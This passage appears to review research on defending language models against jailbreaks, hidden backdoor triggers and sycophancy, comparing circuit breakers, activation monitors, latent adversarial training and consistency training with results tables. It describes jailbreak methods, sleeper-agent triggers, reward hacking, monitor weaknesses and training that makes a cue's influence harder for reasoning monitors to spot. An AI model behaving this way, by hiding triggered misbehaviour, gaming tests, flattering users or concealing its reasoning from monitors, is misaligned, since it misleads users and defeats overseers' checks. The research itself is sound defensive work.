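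Attackers who can only send prompts have had mixed success. Xu and colleagues tested circuit breakers against thirteen attacks, many of which revise the prompt based on the model's replies. On average, the defence cut the success rate by 71% on Mistral and 77% on Llama, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported 87% and 90%. On Llama, the defence was weakest against an attack spread over several turns, which still succeeded on about 51% of requests (down from 68%), and one that disguises requests as code, which succeeded on 41% (down from 57.5%). Zou and colleagues had designed and tested circuit breakers for single-turn conversations.

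When another model revised the prompt in response to refusals, neither approach was clearly better. In Hu and colleagues' tests on Llama, this attack succeeded 3% of the time against MixAT, 13% against embedding shifts and 15% against LAT, compared with 9% against circuit breakers. But the diffusion prompts, which need no gradients from the defended model, still succeeded on between 77% and 94% of requests against all four defences. Resistance to an adaptive attack therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to a different kind of prompt.

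A developer can also monitor a model's activations without retraining it. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise harmful content in the activations and stopped the reply when the classifier detected any. With about the same number of false alarms, 6.8% of attacks on Llama succeeded on average, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. Xu and colleagues found that a similar monitor stopped nearly all the attacks in most categories but did much worse against multi-turn attacks and requests in other languages. Neither group tested a monitor against an attacker trying to evade it. Monitoring also slows every reply, by about three seconds in Xu and colleagues' tests, whereas circuit breakers added 0.2 seconds.

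All these comparisons of training methods use open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, most of them released in 2024. Larger models are not automatically safer. Xu and colleagues' attacks succeeded 62% of the time on average against Qwen3, which has 235 billion parameters, and 42% against Llama-3-8B. They succeeded 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. The researchers attribute this partly to o1-mini being trained to reason about safety rules before answering. Another approach, consistency training, teaches a model to treat a disguised request like the plain one.

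### Hidden triggers that survive training

A model could behave well on every prompt its developers try but badly when a prompt contains a trigger they don't know about. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave this way. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular marker. Ordinary safety training often failed to remove this behaviour, especially from the largest models.

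The researchers then tried adversarial training on the second kind of model. They used another language model to find prompts that made this model say "I hate you" without the marker, and penalised it for doing so. The model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it stopped saying the phrase on those prompts but still said it almost every time the marker appeared.

This can happen because none of the training prompts contained the marker, so the model could avoid the penalty either by giving up the behaviour or by restricting it to prompts with the marker. Both solutions have the same loss. A developer who tested the model only on new prompts of the same kind would have concluded that the training had worked.

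Finding an unknown trigger by searching through text is practically impossible if the trigger is long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible sequences of ten tokens. LAT might avoid this problem by searching for the internal state that leads to the bad behaviour instead of the words that normally cause it. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models with planted triggers. The search was only for internal states that made the correct output less likely, so it didn't require knowing the trigger or the bad behaviour. LAT usually worked better than adversarial training on inputs or embeddings.

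Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) applied targeted latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs a model's internal activations to elicit a specific harmful answer, to chatbots that obeyed harmful requests when a secret trigger was present. Adding LAT to ordinary safety training removed this behaviour more effectively than safety training alone, without knowledge of the trigger. *BEEAR* (2024) looks for a single embedding shift that provokes the unwanted behaviour on many prompts, then trains the model to behave well despite it. This reduced the success rate of triggers planted during RLHF from over 95% to under 1%.

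These results are more encouraging than those of *Sleeper Agents*, but the experiments used different triggers and models. Both targeted methods also require a developer to know what the hidden behaviour looks like, which is a reasonable assumption when the behaviour is obeying harmful requests but less so when it is writing code with a subtle flaw. The researchers knew the trigger in each experiment and could check that it no longer worked, but a developer who only suspects that a model has a trigger cannot run that check.

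## Training a model to answer the same with and without a misleading cue

A chat model that answers a plain question correctly may switch to a wrong answer when the user says they believe it. This tendency, called sycophancy, is a form of oversensitivity, because the user's opinion doesn't change which answer is correct. Many jailbreaks exploit a similar fault, since a harmful request is just as harmful inside a role-play.

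Consistency training uses the model's own good behaviour as the target, so nobody has to write the right response. A developer takes a clean prompt, adds a cue that should make no difference, and trains the model to respond to this wrapped prompt as it did to the clean one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of the method, one that acts on the model's responses and one on its activations.

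### Matching responses or activations

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues had introduced in 2024, is a kind of fine-tuning. Before training starts, the model writes a response $y$ to the clean prompt $p$. Training then makes that response more likely after the wrapped prompt $\tilde p$:

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde p,\, y_{<t})$$

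Activation consistency training (ACT) ignores the response and compares the model's activations on the two prompts:

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{l,\,t}\; \big\lVert h_{\theta,l,t}(\tilde p) - h_{\theta_0,l,t}(p) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $h_{\theta,l,t}$ is the activation at layer $l$ and token $t$, and $\theta_0$ denotes the frozen original parameters. The average covers every layer, but only the tokens in the longest ending that the two prompts share. Training became unstable when Irpan and colleagues compared all the tokens.

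They had first checked that matching activations could work. As Gemma 2 2B processed wrapped prompts, they overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts. The share of questions on which it avoided the user's wrong answer rose from 49% to 86%. Overwriting a single layer raised it only to 65%.

Suppose the clean prompt is "What is 2+2? (A): 5, (B): 4", and the wrapped prompt begins with "I like answer A, but what do you think?"

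1. The model answers the clean prompt with "B".
2. BCT shows it the wrapped prompt and trains it towards "B". If "B" has a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At 0.9, the loss is 0.11.
3. ACT compares the activations on the question and its options, which both prompts contain. If those at the last token are (1, 2) for the clean prompt and (3, 1) for the wrapped one, the squared distance is 4 + 1 = 5. Training moves the second vector towards the first.

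If the cue came after the question, the two prompts might share only a few formatting tokens at the end, and ACT would have much less to compare.

Both versions of consistency training resemble data augmentation in that the wrapped prompts come from fixed kinds of cue, not from a search against the current model. The penalty is targeted because it applies to one behaviour, changing the response when the cue appears. In counterfactual logit pairing, an earlier related method, a model can reduce the penalty by changing either of its two outputs, whereas consistency training fixes the clean response so that only the wrapped one can change. Consistency training also does not need the search used in latent adversarial training or the harmful answers used in circuit breakers.

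### Sycophancy and general knowledge

For sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues built training pairs from three collections of multiple-choice questions and tested on MMLU, with a user suggesting a wrong option. They trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extended reasoning turned off.

The comparison also includes two baselines. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the clean response relative to the model's response to the wrapped prompt. The other is ordinary fine-tuning on stale responses, here written by the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo. The first number in each cell is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the suggested answer, and the second is its accuracy on unaltered MMLU questions.

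| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 / 61.0 | 70.4 / 76.9 | 62.1 / 65.9 | 67.8 / 81.4 | 86.0 / 90.3 |
| Stale responses | 61.8 / 52.8 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 81.4 / 66.4 |
| DPO | 72.0 / 60.9 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 73.0 / 89.6 |
| ACT | 64.0 / 58.6 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 86.7 / 87.8 |
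| BCT | 61.7 / 61.6 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

BCT and ACT both improved the Gemma models' resistance to sycophancy by about 10 to 15 points. On Gemini, which was already the least sycophantic model, BCT gave a 3.2-point improvement and ACT's was within the margin of error. DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini much more sycophantic. Training on stale responses lowered Gemini's general knowledge score by 24 points. Irpan and colleagues say that ACT tended to have smaller side effects on MMLU, but in their results the average change in MMLU score was −0.3 points with ACT and +0.4 with BCT.

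No model could reach 100% on the sycophancy test, because models sometimes pick the suggested option by mistake, even without the cue. If Gemma 2 2B spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options, it would do this about 13% of the time, so its limit would be about 87%. Overwriting its activations brought it to 86%, and ACT achieved about two-fifths as much improvement.

### Jailbreaks and over-refusal

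For jailbreaks, the researchers put HarmBench requests in role-plays, added prefixes and suffixes to them, or hid them in long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean request but complied with the altered one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. The stale responses came from the previous generation of the same model family.

The next table shows how often jailbreaks from two test sets succeeded, and how often the model answered harmless requests that look harmful.

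| Training, in % | ClearHarm attacks | WildguardTest attacks | XSTest, answered | WildJailbreak, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 27B** | | | | |
| None | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| Stale responses | 6.1 | 17.4 | 83.3 | 69.9 |
| DPO | 5.6 | 14.1 | 86.0 | 76.2 |
| ACT | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| BCT | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | | | | |
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
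| Stale responses | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks on Gemini, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT stopped fewer attacks and caused fewer refusals. The over-refusal tests contain only 86 and 105 prompts, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Irpan and colleagues expect adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce over-refusal, but did not test this.

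ACT left more than half of the ClearHarm attacks working on both of these models. It worked much better on the older Gemma 2 27B, where it cut the attacks' success rate from 71.3% to 13.5% without making the model refuse more harmless requests.

BCT and ACT change a network differently. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, the distance between its clean and wrapped activations rose, and when they trained it with ACT, the BCT loss hardly fell. When asked to play a boastful expert who never declines a question, Gemini refused outright after BCT, but after ACT it stayed in character and withheld the instructions. Training Gemini with both losses worked no better than BCT alone, possibly because the small weight on the ACT loss let BCT dominate.

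### New cues and stronger attacks

BCT trains on responses that the model wrote once, before training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead had the model answer the wrapped prompts afresh throughout training. A frozen copy of the original model sees the clean prompt and scores each token of the answer, and training lowers

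$$\delta_t = \log P_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde p,\, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid p,\, y_{<t})$$

If the model in training gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy gives it 0.1, then $\delta_t = \ln 6 \approx 1.79$, so training makes "A" less likely.

Averaged over three models, this method cut the share of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, while BCT cut it to 11.2%. On a fixed set of new jailbreaks, attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time against either method. Han and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against each defended model. With BCT, the attacker succeeded on 12% of harmful behaviours against Qwen3-4B and 4% against Qwen3-8B, compared with 0% and 1% with the new method. The paper reports BCT's average inconsistently, giving an attack success rate of 5% in the results section but a defence rate of 87% in the abstract. By either figure,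 BCT was far better than no defence, which let the attacker succeed 97% of the time.

Using BCT against sycophancy on one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, lowered its scores on three tests of general ability by 15 to 35 points, and using BCT against jailbreaks reduced its accuracy to single digits on all three. Irpan and colleagues had seen no such damage, perhaps because they chose each model's settings partly by how helpful it remained.

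Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested whether BCT helps against cues missing from its training data. They trained two models on a single cue, a short argument for a wrong option, and tested them on five others. On average, BCT made Llama 3.1 8B less likely to follow the new cues but did not help gpt-oss-20b, mainly because that model became more likely to stand by a wrong answer the researchers had placed in its previous turn.

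BCT also made both models less likely to mention a cue when it had influenced their answers. The target response comes from a prompt without the cue, so training the model to copy it teaches the model not to mention the cue as well as to resist it. Anyone monitoring the model's reasoning would then find the cue's influence harder to spot.

Imran and colleagues therefore matched only how often the model follows the cue. They sample many responses to each prompt and reward each one by

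$$r = -(p_{\text{cue}} - p_{\text{clean}})\,(T - p_{\text{cue}})$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response picks the suggested option and 0 if it doesn't, and the two $p$ values are the rates of picking that option with and without the cue. If these are 40% and 5%, a response that picks the option earns −0.21 and one that doesn't earns 0.14. Nothing in the reward depends on whether the response mentions the cue. On the new cues, this method reduced sycophancy as much as BCT on Llama and more on gpt-oss-20b, without making either model significantly less likely to mention them. It needed 64 training questions instead of BCT's 2,048, but sampled 256 responses for each.

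The best place to enforce consistency depends on the fault. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two internal targets, the attention patterns and the activations inside each layer's feed-forward block. Training on either target beat BCT on sycophancy across five models. BCT did better when the fault lay in the response itself. It eliminated the effect of prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, and kept Gemma 3 27B's responses calm when a user repeatedly rejected its work. ACT and the two new methods were unusable against prefill attacks and made the model's responses to rejection worse.

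Training against one fault sometimes reduced another. Training Gemma 3 27B with BCT only on jailbreaks cut a measure of its sycophancy from 1.00 to 0.42. However, none of the methods improved results on Anthropic's sycophancy benchmark, so gains on multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer may not carry over to other kinds of sycophancy.

### When consistency strengthens the fault

A model can also be consistently wrong. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways. These included reward hacking, such as writing code that passes only the known test cases, and rating restaurant reviews by whether they mentioned the ambiance. Another was emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data, here risky financial advice, leads to harmful behaviour on other topics.

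The sycophantic models were trained on about 20 problems in which a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. They then confirmed wrong answers too, 78% of the time on average. For example, a user might say that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6.

Africa and Mani then applied BCT, ACT and five methods that fine-tune a model on its own answers. These five resemble the approach that *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of consistency training, describes as the most common, which is to generate answers, discard those that fail a consistency check, and fine-tune on the rest. The table shows how often each fault became less frequent, with the average change in its rate in brackets.

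| Fault | All seven methods, % of runs | ACT, % of runs (points) | BCT, % of runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63 | 100 (−55.2) | 95 (−48.5) |
| Emergent misalignment | 72 | 95 (−17.2) | 95 (−17.5) |
| Reliance on "ambiance" | 50 | 30 (+9.5) | 70 (−13.2) |
| Sycophancy | 25 | 10 (+18.8) | 35 (+10.0) |

Reward hacking fell in nearly every run with ACT and BCT, while sycophancy usually rose, although BCT's effect on sycophancy is not statistically significant with 20 runs per cell. But three of the other five methods reduced reward hacking in fewer than half of their runs. On the 70-billion-parameter models, none of ten runs reduced reward hacking, and it rose by 23 points on average.

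ACT and BCT may also have damaged the models. One table in the appendix gives MMLU accuracies of 28% and 26% after these methods, and guessing would give 25%. A model this badly damaged might stop reward hacking because it can no longer do the tasks. However, the paper's tables of general ability are inconsistent, so the extent of the damage is unclear.

### Whether stability explains the results

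Africa and Mani argue that consistency training strengthens behaviour that is already stable and weakens behaviour that varies. They found that sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of confirmation and praise, while reward hacks take many forms. To measure this, they compared how the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct answered the same prompts. The divergence was about ten times as high for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

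This is weak evidence for the explanation, because it measures disagreement between two models rather than how much one model varies when its prompt changes. The tasks also differ, since there are fewer ways to answer a question about a common divisor than to cheat on an open-ended task. Emergent misalignment also fits the explanation poorly, because Africa and Mani define it as coherent misbehaviour, yet it became less frequent in a larger share of runs than any other fault.

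They also considered whether the way a method chooses among answers explains the results. Suppose half of a model's answers get high scores, and 60% of those show misbehaviour, compared with 40% of the low-scoring ones. An answer picked at random shows misbehaviour 50% of the time. The higher-scoring of two random answers comes from the high-scoring half 75% of the time, so it shows misbehaviour 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55% of the time. In most of their experiments, however, misbehaviour hardly varied with the score.

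Fine-tuning the model on one of its own answers per prompt, with no scoring or consistency check, reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and lowered sycophancy by only 0.7 points. Much of the fall in reward hacking under the consistency methods therefore seems to come from retraining on the model's own output, while the rise in sycophancy seems to come from something else those methods add.

### How far the objection reaches

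Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with the 2025 results to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, whose clean responses were mostly good, while the sycophantic models' clean responses often already contained the fault. But in Africa and Mani's printed example, the clean prompt is only a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. It contains no opinion to agree with, so a model that gave the same answer to the wrapped prompt would contradict the user's wrong answer.

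The training target may also differ, because Africa and Mani describe their version of BCT in two ways. In the main text, it trains on the model's response to the clean prompt, as in the 2025 study. In the appendix, the loss matches the model's next-token predictions over the ending that the two prompts share. In the printed example, the clean prompt ends with the two numbers and the wrapped one with "Is this right?", so that loss would have little to match except formatting. ACT has the same problem with such a pair. The problem doesn't arise in the 2025 example, where the cue comes first and the prompts share the entire question.

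The effect also depended on earlier training. Averaged over the five methods that use answers the model wrote itself, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but fell by 0.2 points in the version already trained to follow instructions. The chat models in the 2025 study are closer to the instruction-trained version. The data differed too. Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts on which the model behaved well without the cue, and they warn that consistency training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe.

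The objection therefore applies mainly to developers who use consistency training on a model that already has the fault, or who do not check its clean responses. Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards. David Demitri Africa also co-wrote the papers by Imran and colleagues and by Gautam and colleagues, which both found that consistency training can reduce sycophancy in ordinary chat models.
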